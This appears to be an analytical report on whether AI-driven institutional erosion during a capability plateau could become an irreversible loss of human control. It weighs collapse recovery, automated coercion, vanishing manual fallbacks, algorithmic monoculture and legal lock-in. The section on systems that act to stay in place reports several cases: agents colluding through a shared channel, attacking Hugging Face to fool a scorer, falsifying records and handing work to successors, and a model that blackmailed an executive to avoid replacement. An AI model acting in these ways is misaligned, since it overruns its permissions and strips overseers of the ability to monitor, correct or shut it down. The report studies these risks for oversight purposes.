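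Rodriguez thinks extinction within about a generation would be very unlikely even after a nuclear winter that left 90% of people dead, and fairly unlikely even after a disaster that killed 99.99% and left 800,000 people alive. Survivors could live on leftover supplies while they learned to farm and fish.

Her confidence depends partly on how many separate groups the survivors would form. Suppose 8 million people live in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all die out is $0.99^{800}$, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, the chance is 45%. If a single cause decided every group's fate, it would be 99%. Rodriguez acknowledges that extinction would be more likely than she calculates if the groups' fates were linked.

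Different groups could die out for the same reason if they had all lost the same skills. Rodriguez describes the Franklin expedition, in which more than 100 men slowly died in the Arctic because they couldn't hunt as the local Inuit did. City dwellers who had handed most practical thinking to AI might be in a similar position. But Rodriguez estimates that between one and two billion people are subsistence farmers, and losing a scoring model would hardly affect many of them.

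Surviving a collapse would still leave people far from recovery. In a separate draft, written in 2019 and 2020, Rodriguez asked whether survivors who had fallen back to hunting and gathering would regain modern technology. Farming began independently in several places, so she thinks people would probably reinvent it in a suitable climate. Industrialisation began only once, so the chance of it happening again is much harder to judge. But survivors would have books, engines and scrap metal to learn from, and she guesses that these would make the process 3 to 90 times faster than the first time.

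Rodriguez's best guess is that recovery would take 100 to 3,700 years, and her pessimistic range extends to 33,000. Judging by how long the human genus has survived, the chance that natural disasters would wipe people out within 3,700 years is only about 0.4%. She puts the overall chance of recovery between 97% and 99.99%.

These odds are less reliable than they appear because they count only natural causes of extinction and assume that people who survive long enough will recover. When Rodriguez published the draft, she warned that parts of it were likely to be substantially wrong. She had also come to think that permanent stagnation was somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme warming might make farming much harder for hundreds of thousands of years.

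Jehn (2024), in *How long until recovery after collapse?*, estimates that the same recovery would take about 5,000 years (range 3,400 to 8,500) under good conditions. He thinks people would probably return to a pre-industrial level if the collapse hadn't ruined the environment, but he considers anything beyond that quite uncertain. Humanity has already used much of the easily accessible coal, although ruins would contain plenty of refined metal. China cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80% to 25% in 50 years, but it could learn from countries that had already industrialised, and no such countries would exist after a global collapse.

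Jehn also cites a study of population declines over the past 30,000 years, which found that societies with more frequent declines tended to recover faster. Modern civilisation has had little experience of such declines, so it may recover more slowly.

Haydn Belfield, who has written a book chapter on collapse and recovery, says in a comment on Happier World's *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?* that he thinks a collapse is unlikely to lead to extinction or be unrecoverable, though he doesn't rule out either. He considers it more important which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world, since they might be much worse for future progress than today's.

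A collapse that destroyed power grids and supply chains would also shut down the scoring models, because data centres need electricity and replacement chips. Survivors would have to decide for themselves who gets food and shelter, so they would regain control over what little remained of their institutions.

Plateaued AI could still make rebuilding harder if people kept know-how only in AI systems. A water company whose staff get all their repair instructions from a language model would lose those instructions when the power failed, unless it also had printed manuals. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026), which models how civilisations collapse and recover, treats the extent and speed of recovery as things people can improve in advance. It recommends stores of essential knowledge and seed banks such as the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, which holds over a million samples. But somebody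 has to fund and maintain these, and a government that can't plan ahead may not do so.

### Whether raising other risks is enough

Even if erosion alone is unlikely to cause an unrecoverable collapse, it may make other disasters more likely. Ord calls something an existential risk factor if it raises the chance of an existential catastrophe without being one. His main example is war between great powers, which could lead countries to develop and use more dangerous weapons and make them less able to cooperate against other threats.

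We can measure a risk factor by how much the total risk would fall without it. Ord put the total existential risk over the next century at about one in six. He guessed that about a tenth of this would disappear if people knew that the great powers would not fight one another. Great-power war would then account for more than one percentage point, more than most of the individual risks he examined.

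Ord suggests looking for risk factors among things that weaken humanity's ability to make good decisions, and institutional erosion is an obvious candidate. A health ministry that relies on a model trained on past outbreaks might miss an engineered virus that spreads in an unfamiliar way. A missile officer who has spent years approving a program's recommendations might be less likely than Petrov to distrust a false alarm.

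A higher chance of nuclear war or an engineered pandemic is not an existential catastrophe in the ordinary sense of the words. Smoking, similarly, raises the chance of lung cancer, but most smokers never get it. If institutional erosion raises the chance of an unrecoverable pandemic this century from 1% to 2%, there is still a 98% chance that the pandemic doesn't happen and people can go on repairing their institutions. Adding the risk from erosion to the risk from pandemics would also count the same pandemic twice.

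But Cotton-Barratt and Ord define an existential catastrophe as any event that destroys a large share of expected value, whether directly or by making another disaster more likely. Suppose the future is worth 100 without the pandemic and 0 with it. If erosion raised the risk of the pandemic from 1% to 2%, the expected value would fall from 99 to 98, which is far less than a 50% loss. If erosion raised the risk to 70%, the expected value would fall to 30, and the erosion would count as an existential catastrophe even if the pandemic never happened.

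Nobody has shown that erosion could have an effect that large, so it currently counts as a risk factor under both answers. The label barely affects how much erosion matters, since preventing one percentage point of existential risk is equally valuable whatever the risk is called. But someone who claims that erosion permanently ends human control has to explain why nobody could reverse it, whereas someone who calls it a risk factor only has to show that it makes an existential disaster more likely. If erosion is a risk factor, there are also more ways to reduce the danger, because governments could dismantle warheads or stockpile protective equipment even if they failed to repair their institutions.

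### When disaster comes before recovery

The amount of risk that erosion adds depends on how long it lasts. Suppose that an eroded society has a 2% chance of recovery each year and a 0.1% chance of an unrecoverable disaster. If these rates stay constant, the chance that the disaster comes first is

$$\frac{0.1}{2+0.1} \approx 4.8\%$$

Erosion causes only part of this risk, because a society with healthy institutions faces disasters too. If its yearly risk were 0.05%, its chance of disaster over the same period would be $0.05/(2+0.05) \approx 2.4\%$. Erosion accounts for the difference, a little over two percentage points.

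The disaster could be a nuclear war. Suppose the yearly chance of one is 2% in an eroded world and 1% in a healthy one, and that one such war in 20 leads to an unrecoverable collapse. These figures give the yearly risks of 0.1% and 0.05% used above. But if Rodriguez is roughly right about recovery, one in 20 is too pessimistic. If only one war in 1,000 led to such a collapse, the 4.8% would fall to about 0.1%. Any estimate of the danger from erosion therefore depends heavily on how well people could rebuild after a collapse.

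It also depends on how quickly people can repair their institutions. The next table keeps the yearly risks at 0.1% and 0.05% and varies the chance of recovery.

| Yearly chance of recovery | Disaster first, with erosion | Disaster in the same period, without erosion | Added by erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.8% | 2.4% | 2.3 points |
| 0.2% | 33% | 20% | 13 points |
| 0.02% | 83% | 71% | 12 points |

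When recovery is ten times slower, erosion adds almost six times as much risk. Slowing recovery by another factor of ten makes disaster much more likely but doesn't increase erosion's share. Recovery would then take 5,000 years on average, and even a society with healthy institutions would probably suffer the disaster within that time.

### If the plateau ends

A plateau might also be temporary. AI could stop improving for 20 years because data or energy ran short, then start again once somebody solved the problem. Institutions that had weakened in the meantime would have to govern AI much more capable than the systems that weakened them.

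Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gap between what AI can do and how well people can control it:

$$G(t) = C_{\text{AI}}(t) - C_{\text{control}}(t)$$

$C_{\text{AI}}$ stands for the AI capabilities that have real consequences, and $C_{\text{control}}$ for people's ability to understand, test, monitor, restrict and interrupt AI. Neither has an agreed scale, so any numbers are only illustrative. Suppose that AI is at 50 and control is at 60 when progress stops in 2030. If erosion reduces control by 2% a year, it falls to about 40 by 2050. The gap, $C_{\text{AI}} - C_{\text{control}}$, has then gone from −10 to +10 even though AI hasn't improved, so control is already below AI capabilities when progress resumes. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that a widening gap doesn't by itself prove that control is inadequate, since the safeguards may have had plenty of margin.

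A long plateau could also lead organisations to give AI more access than they would give a new technology. A benefits office might connect its scoring model to tax records and the payment system because the model has behaved predictably for 15 years. If the supplier then replaced the model with a much more capable system through a routine update, the new system would inherit all those permissions.

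How suddenly capabilities rose again would depend on why progress had stopped. If a shortage of energy had stopped it, capabilities would probably rise gradually as companies built more power stations. If researchers had been missing an idea while companies kept building data centres, capabilities could rise much faster once somebody found it.

The end of a plateau may also be more likely than the other hazards. Suppose that each year there is a 3% chance that progress resumes and a 2% chance that institutions recover. The probability that progress resumes first is then about $3/(2+3) = 60\%$. If the new AI would permanently take control from weakened institutions in 10% of cases and from healthy ones in 5%, erosion adds $60\% \times (10\% - 5\%) = 3$ percentage points of risk. This is slightly more than in the first nuclear example, though the numbers are invented.

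But a pause would also give people time to adapt, and some industries have used such time well. Airliners have flown at about the same speed since the 1960s, while fatal accidents per flight have fallen by well over 90%. Investigators studied the crashes, and airlines and manufacturers applied the lessons to aircraft that still worked in much the same way.

A pause in AI could similarly let auditors learn how systems fail, courts settle who is liable, and researchers develop better ways to control the next generation. Governments would also have time to set up a network of bodies, proposed by Kasirzadeh, that would monitor how AI's harms build up in different sectors, much as financial regulators watch for threats to the whole financial system. In the numerical example, if control improved by 2% a year instead of declining, it would reach about 89 by 2050, and AI could improve a great deal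 before catching up with it.

Some of this experience would go out of date. An auditor who had spent 20 years checking scoring models might not know how to check an agent that behaves differently when it detects a test. Aviation also had an advantage that public administration lacks, because plane crashes are much harder to overlook than unfair benefit decisions. As AI becomes familiar, the fear that Jedlička expects to drive resistance may fade. A government that believed the plateau was permanent might then close its AI testing teams to save money, and have to rebuild them just as the systems started improving again.

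## What would turn recoverable erosion into permanent loss

A society that has lost control can keep trying to regain it until a disaster strikes or AI starts improving again. Soldiers can refuse orders, operators can switch systems off and do the work by hand, neighbouring countries can send help, and parliaments can change the law. The loss becomes permanent only if all of these remedies fail, and each could fail for a different reason.

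### Coercion that needs few people

A ruler who wants to crush a protest needs people to do it. Kulveit and colleagues count this as one way ordinary people keep some influence over the state, because soldiers and police can refuse. In Madagascar in October 2025, an elite army unit told other soldiers not to shoot at protesters and then joined the crowd. The president fled within days. The refusal brought down a government that had seemed to have the army's support, although a colonel from the unit took power rather than the public.

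Weapons and policing that work without staff would close this route, even if they had no aims of their own. In the 1970s East Germany fitted its border fence with tens of thousands of devices that fired metal fragments at anyone who touched a wire. Unlike the border guards, some of whom had fled to the West, the devices couldn't desert. But the government removed them by the end of 1984, partly under pressure from West Germany, whose loans it needed. When crowds gathered at the Berlin checkpoints in November 1989, the officers on duty had to decide what to do, and they opened the gates.

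Newer tools extend further into daily life. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in March 2025 that Iranian police used an app called Nazer to enforce the compulsory headscarf. Officers and approved volunteers enter the number plate of a car carrying an uncovered woman, the system texts the owner a warning, and police can impound the car after repeated reports. The software sends the warnings automatically, but people still have to report the women and tow the cars.

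Suppose an order fails if any unit it depends on refuses, and each unit independently has a 2% chance of refusing. The order fails 98% of the time with 200 units ($1 - 0.98^{200}$) and 18% of the time with ten. Real refusals spread from unit to unit and don't always stop an operation, but a ruler who needs fewer people still has fewer who could refuse.

If AI plateaued at the level of tools, a ruler would need fewer people to stay in power, but would still need some. Non-agentic systems can recognise faces, block bank cards and fire at whatever crosses a line, but they can't repair themselves, drag someone out of a house or run a city whose people have stopped cooperating.

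A ruling group might buy these tools to stay in power. But a police force that is short of staff might also buy cameras, then drones, then a program that issues fines, each time to save money. No one in the second case wants to rule forever, and the next government could dismantle the system. Unintended erosion of this kind therefore doesn't make the loss permanent by itself, but it makes it much easier for a later ruler to do so, because that ruler inherits a police force that already works with a tenth of the officers.

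The warning sign is a fall in the number of people whose cooperation a government needs to carry out an unpopular order, such as arresting a thousand people in a week. Such a fall is a warning even if the current government is a good one. The RAND report *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) proposes a general version of this measure, the size of the smallest group that can settle a decision.

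### Losing the ability to run vital services by hand

Switching a system off is an option only if people can manage without it. Losing the system at a benefits office may delay benefits, but losing the ones that run power, water, payments and food distribution may cause deaths.

Recent failures, none caused by AI, show what a fallback involves. On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power within seconds. By the next morning the Spanish grid operator had restored almost all of its supply, using current from France and Morocco and hydroelectric stations that can start without outside electricity. The same month, hackers attacked the British retailer Marks & Spencer. Staff went back to pen and paper for part of the food business, which left gaps on the shelves, and the company took no online clothing orders for about six weeks. When hackers hit the aluminium producer Norsk Hydro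 in 2019, some plants asked retired workers to help run the machines the old way, but those workers might not have been available ten years later.

Non-agentic systems could easily cause this kind of loss. A grid company might buy a program that recommends which lines to switch and when. If operators always follow it, the skill of making those decisions disappears as older staff retire, just as caseworkers' skills would.

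How long a return would take depends mostly on how many people can still teach. Suppose a country needs 400 operators to run its grid without the program, and each skilled operator can train two others a year while working. If 60 skilled operators are left, there will be 180 after one year and 540 after two. If only five are left, it takes four years to pass 400. If there are none, the country has to start from manuals, trial and error, or foreign teachers, and this calculation no longer applies.

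Retraining people in two to four years would be quick by the standards of an existential catastrophe, but people can survive only a few days without water, and most supermarkets would run short of fresh food within a week if deliveries stopped. So a country without a fallback can't rely on retraining to get through a sudden failure, however good the training is.

A grid company whose staff can no longer make switching decisions themselves can still gradually stop relying on the program that recommends them. The program can keep working while the company trains people to take over. Until they are ready, no one can credibly threaten to turn the product off next week, which gives the supplier a strong bargaining position. A gradual exit becomes impossible only if nobody is able to teach the work, or if the system breaks down for good before the trainees finish.

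Governments can also rebuild a fallback that businesses have let lapse. Swedes use very little cash, and many shops can't take card payments when their data connection fails. In 2025 Sweden's central bank was working to make it possible, by July 2026, for people to buy essentials such as food and medicine by card during an outage.

A utility could run a drill to test whether it could recover from losing its software. It would turn the software off in one district, count how many days its staff could keep customers supplied, and compare that with the time it would need to restore the software or train more people. It would be a warning sign if the number of days fell from one drill to the next, or if managers cancelled the drill because they now considered it too dangerous.

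### The same systems everywhere

Spain could draw power from France and Morocco because their grids had kept working. If every country depended on the same few models and suppliers, they might all fail at once, leaving no unaffected society to copy or ask for help.

Researchers call this dependence algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farmers who all plant the same crop. *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses a mathematical model of two firms hiring from the same pool of candidates. If the firms rank candidates separately, the second firm to hire adds new information about whoever is left, but if they share a ranking, it just takes the next name on the list, along with any mistake in it. In the model, each firm can have a reason to adopt the shared ranking because it is more accurate than the firm's own judgment, even though the two firms together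 end up with worse employees.

The effect on the person being judged can be much larger. Suppose a model wrongly rejects 5% of good applicants. If a good applicant applies to ten employers with independent models, the chance of being wrongly rejected by all of them is $0.05^{10}$, or about one in ten trillion. If all ten use the same model, the chance is 5%.

Buying AI from different suppliers helps less than one might expect, because their models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.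 If AI plateaued at its 2026 level, this similarity would probably persist, because the leading models already learn from much the same text.

*Memetic Capture* describes a possible example. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as a moody and manipulative character called Sydney. Conversations with Sydney spread through news articles and social media, where developers gather training data. Researchers found they could easily prompt other companies' models into similar behaviour.

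Some of the conditions for a monoculture already exist. *Who's in Charge* cites a 2025 figure of over 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, illustrated the loss of human agency for them with a hypothetical world in which people delegate key activities to the same tools from the two largest AI companies. One anonymous respondent gave a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if things go on as they are, partly because cheap safeguards seldom address gradual disempowerment or the lock-in of values. Sienicki and Sienicki argue more cautiously that failures may become correlated if essential institutions share models or infrastructure, but that this doesn't establish an existential outcome.

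Shared errors are much easier to produce than a shared loss of control. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines and hospitals had to cancel flights and appointments. Nearly all of its customers' machines were working again within about a week, often because technicians restarted them one by one. China was barely affected because few organisations there used the product. Using the same software would leave countries without outside help only if they also all depended on it, and two countries can use the same model while only one of them has kept staff who can overrule it.

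For each vital service, a fairly simple sign would therefore be the number of countries that still run it without the leading suppliers' systems and have enough trained people to lend some to a neighbour. A fall from 100 such countries to 50 would matter much less than a fall from three to none.

### Contracts and laws that make removal costly

Removing an AI system might be illegal or ruinously expensive even if a government could manage without it. The supplier's contract may run for 25 years with a large exit fee. A statute may require officials to use the system's score, or a court may rule that owners of automated companies have a constitutional right to operate them. These barriers can arise even if the systems are non-agentic. A plateau could even encourage them, since suppliers that can't offer a better model next year have more reason to keep customers by making it hard to leave.

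But people who can write a binding rule can usually undo it, and when they can't, it's mostly because someone stops them. Honduras's constitution limited presidents to one term and declared that nobody could ever change this. In 2015 the country's Supreme Court set the limit aside anyway, and the president won a second term two years later. The case shows that declaring a rule permanent achieves little without people who are willing to enforce it.

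Money is a similar obstacle. When the British Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, it agreed to pay the slave owners £20 million, around 40% of the government's yearly spending. The enslaved people got nothing, and taxpayers didn't finish paying off the debt until 2015. Entrenched owners delayed abolition and made it far more unjust than it should have been, but they couldn't prevent it, because a state can borrow, pay in instalments, or refuse to honour a claim.

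In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, and if it had become law, any Congress could have repealed it before it expired. In December President Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a later president can revoke that order.

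This condition slows recovery, sometimes by generations, but prevents it only if something else has already left the people who could change the law unable to do so. The details of contracts and liability rules are more telling signs. A government should worry if a contract denies it access to its own records or forbids its staff from doing the same work in parallel. It should worry more if officials can be sued for the result when they override a score, but not when they follow a bad one.

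### Systems that act to stay in place

In all of this, any resistance to removing the AI comes from people. An AI agent that acted to keep its own position would change that. It might hide faults from the auditor, copy itself to another company's servers, or persuade a minister that switching it off would be reckless. People could then fail to regain control even if they had noticed the problem, agreed on what to do and kept the necessary skills.

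An incident in July 2026 shows some of what existing agents can do. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into software, and flaws in the test made some agents' tasks impossible. The agents were meant to work in isolation, but roughly 1,200 of them discovered they could leave one another messages through a shared system for installing software, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, counted more than 70,000 messages and files within a few days. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

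They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so they could fool it into passing them. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. The agent that had set up the message board passed its research to a successor with the same task, so its project continued after its run ended. This is probably the most worrying detail for anyone who hopes to control agents by switching them off one at a time.

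The incident does not show that the agents would resist removal. METR agreed with OpenAI to investigate seven questions, none of which was whether agents resist being shut down. Some agents deliberately ended their own runs because this would send the others useful information about the scorer. Agents also worked hard to falsify the records of their actions, but in the cases METR saw, they explained this as a way to trick the scorer. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The attack slowed when many runs ended on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't establish, and Hugging Face cut off the agents' access the next day. OpenAI has said that agents kept compromising its own systems after that, but METR did not examine this.

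Contrived experiments provide more direct evidence. In Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, models acted as an email assistant in a fictional company. They were given information showing that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the model few other ways to protect its position, and they knew of no such case in real use. Sienicki and Sienicki explain that this behaviour doesn't require anything like fear, because an agent may have to keep running to finish its task. They add that this doesn't mean every capable system must resist human intervention.

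Agents at a 2026-style plateau might not be able to resist successfully. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* judged that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Secure AI Now's summary of the report, *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, says the agents lacked the judgment and reliability to make a rogue deployment withstand a serious investigation.

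That reassurance depends on someone being able to investigate seriously. Three people spent six days on OpenAI's premises investigating the Hugging Face attack. To analyze about 1,300 very long transcripts, they used roughly $400,000 worth of donated computing and had to leave much of the work to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. If erosion left fewer people able to do this work, AI agents could become harder to remove even if they never improved.

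A clear sign of this condition would be agents that keep running, or reappear, after their operators try to shut them down. A less dramatic sign would be an organisation that doesn't know how many agents it is running or what they can access.

### Which combinations would be enough

None of these conditions seems sufficient alone at a tool-level plateau. The table gives a rough judgment of some combinations.

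| Combination | What could still bring recovery | Could the loss be permanent? |
|---|---|---|
| No manual fallback, same systems everywhere | People retrain while the systems keep running | Only if every generation puts it off or no one can relearn the work |
| The same, plus legal entrenchment | Lawmakers repeal the rules and pay the costs | Slower to reverse, but much the same |
| Automated coercion and legal entrenchment in one country | A ruler's death, foreign pressure, help from exiles | Unlikely, though it could last for generations |
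| Automated coercion everywhere, no fallback, no independent rivals | Splits among the rulers, or successors who change course | Possibly, if AI can replace nearly all the staff |
| Agents that resist removal, no fallback, same systems everywhere | People who can find the agents and cut their power or access | Possibly, if the agents can also maintain what they run on |

The first two rows describe unintended erosion involving non-agentic systems. A sudden failure would put such a society in serious danger. But if the systems keep working, people remain free to train operators, and the systems do not resist. People might postpone this training for a very long time, because it costs money now and helps mostly later. For the loss to be permanent, every later generation would have to postpone it too, or people would have to lose the ability to relearn. It is hard to see how a program that only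 makes recommendations could guarantee either.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* argues that institutional losses would stay contained if they affected only one area of government, but become dangerous when the economy, politics and culture decay together. If AI plateaued at the level of a tool, people could still interrupt the spread of decay from one to another.

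The last two rows come closer to permanence, and in both something stops people from trying to reverse the erosion. In the fourth row, a ruling group stops them. Tools that need few staff would make the group more secure, but only AI at about replacement level, as in *AGI and Lock-in*, would remove the last people who could defect. In the fifth row, the agents themselves stop them. Agents like those of 2026 would still need people to build chips and repair power stations, so they would have trouble resisting people who were determined to remove them. But people who could no longer tell what the agents were doing, or who would starve without them, might never try to remove them.

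Multiplying separate probabilities could underestimate the chance of these combinations, because one event could cause all the conditions in a combination. If three conditions each had a 20% chance and were independent, the chance of all three occurring would be 0.8%. But a government fighting a long war might automate its police, remove human checks from the power grid and make its allies buy the same systems. If such a war had a 10% chance of happening and brought about all three conditions half the time, the combined chance would be at least 5%.

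### Measuring how much influence people have left

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking human influence separately in the economy, culture and the state. For the economy, they suggest counting AI's share of national income separately from labour and capital, and measuring how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much it spends without supervision. For culture, they suggest measuring how much widely consumed content AI produces and how deep people's relationships with AI are. For the state, they suggest measuring AI's role in courts, policymaking and security forces, and the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it.

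Most of these measure how much AI people use, which isn't the same as how much influence they have lost. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* makes this objection, noting that programmers who have AI write all their code may have lost control of their work or may simply be getting more done. The post suggests adding other evidence, such as interviews with the people involved, and names "rubber-stamping" as a possible sign of disempowerment. A benefits office could test for rubber-stamping by slipping some obviously wrong recommendations into the pile and counting how many the caseworkers approve. A commenter warns that such tests miss cases where staff spot the fault but the organisation does nothing because it fears liability.

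*Memetic Capture* offers a formula for a Cultural Human Influence Index:

$$\text{C-HII} = w_p\pi_p + w_s\pi_s + w_r\pi_r + w_d\pi_d$$

The four terms stand for the share of popular culture that people create, the share of decisions about its distribution that people make, how much people interact with one another instead of with AI, and how diverse AI's output is. The weights $w$ add up to 1. With equal weights and scores of 0.8, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.7, the index is 0.7. Suppose platforms then hire human editors, which raises the second score to 0.8, and people start talking mostly to chatbots, which lowers the third to 0.5. The index is still 0.7.

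The proposal partly deals with this by requiring a review whenever any score falls by more than a set amount within twelve months. That would catch a sudden drop but could miss gradual erosion. If the trigger were five percentage points, a score that fell by four points a year could go from 90 to 50 in a decade without a review. A second trigger based on the total fall since the first measurement would catch this gradual decline.

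Measures of influence can also count good luck as control. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), which models how a system that only gives advice can erode a person's control, criticises an existing mathematical measure called POWER for this. POWER is roughly the average value someone could obtain across many possible goals, so a claimant who receives a generous payment whatever she says or does would score highly, even though she can't influence anything. A useful measure would track how much the result changes when people try to change it. For a government office, one could look at how often appeals succeed and whether successful appeals lead to changes in policy. Under Robodebt, successful appeals did not lead to such changes for years.

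Moon and Boudreaux come closer to an answer by looking at which groups can settle a decision. Suppose a seven-member council decides by simple majority. Any four members can settle a question, so there are 35 smallest winning groups. If the law then requires a favourable score from a model before the council can approve anything, every group that can approve something must include the model. The same seven members still vote, but they can no longer approve a proposal that scores badly. Moon and Boudreaux also describe a subtler route, in which AI selects the options that reach the council. They treat a single smallest winning group that settles every question as the end state. That alone doesn't prove the loss is irreversible, since the group could still lose its power later.

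According to Moon and Boudreaux, there were no widely accepted metrics for this erosion as of April 2026. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, mentioned a Gradual Disempowerment Index as an emerging project in an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025. The website *Tracking AI Influence* gathers indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and society. Neither is yet an established record that could show whether human influence is rising or falling.

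Moon and Boudreaux's most useful recommendation for the question of permanence may be that organisations check whether they could restore human decision-making. The benefits office could switch off both programs for two weeks every year and count the claims its staff decide correctly. If they managed 900 a day in 2027 and 400 in 2031, the office would know that it was losing the ability to return to human decision-making, and roughly how fast. The drill would also give younger caseworkers some of the practice they otherwise never get.
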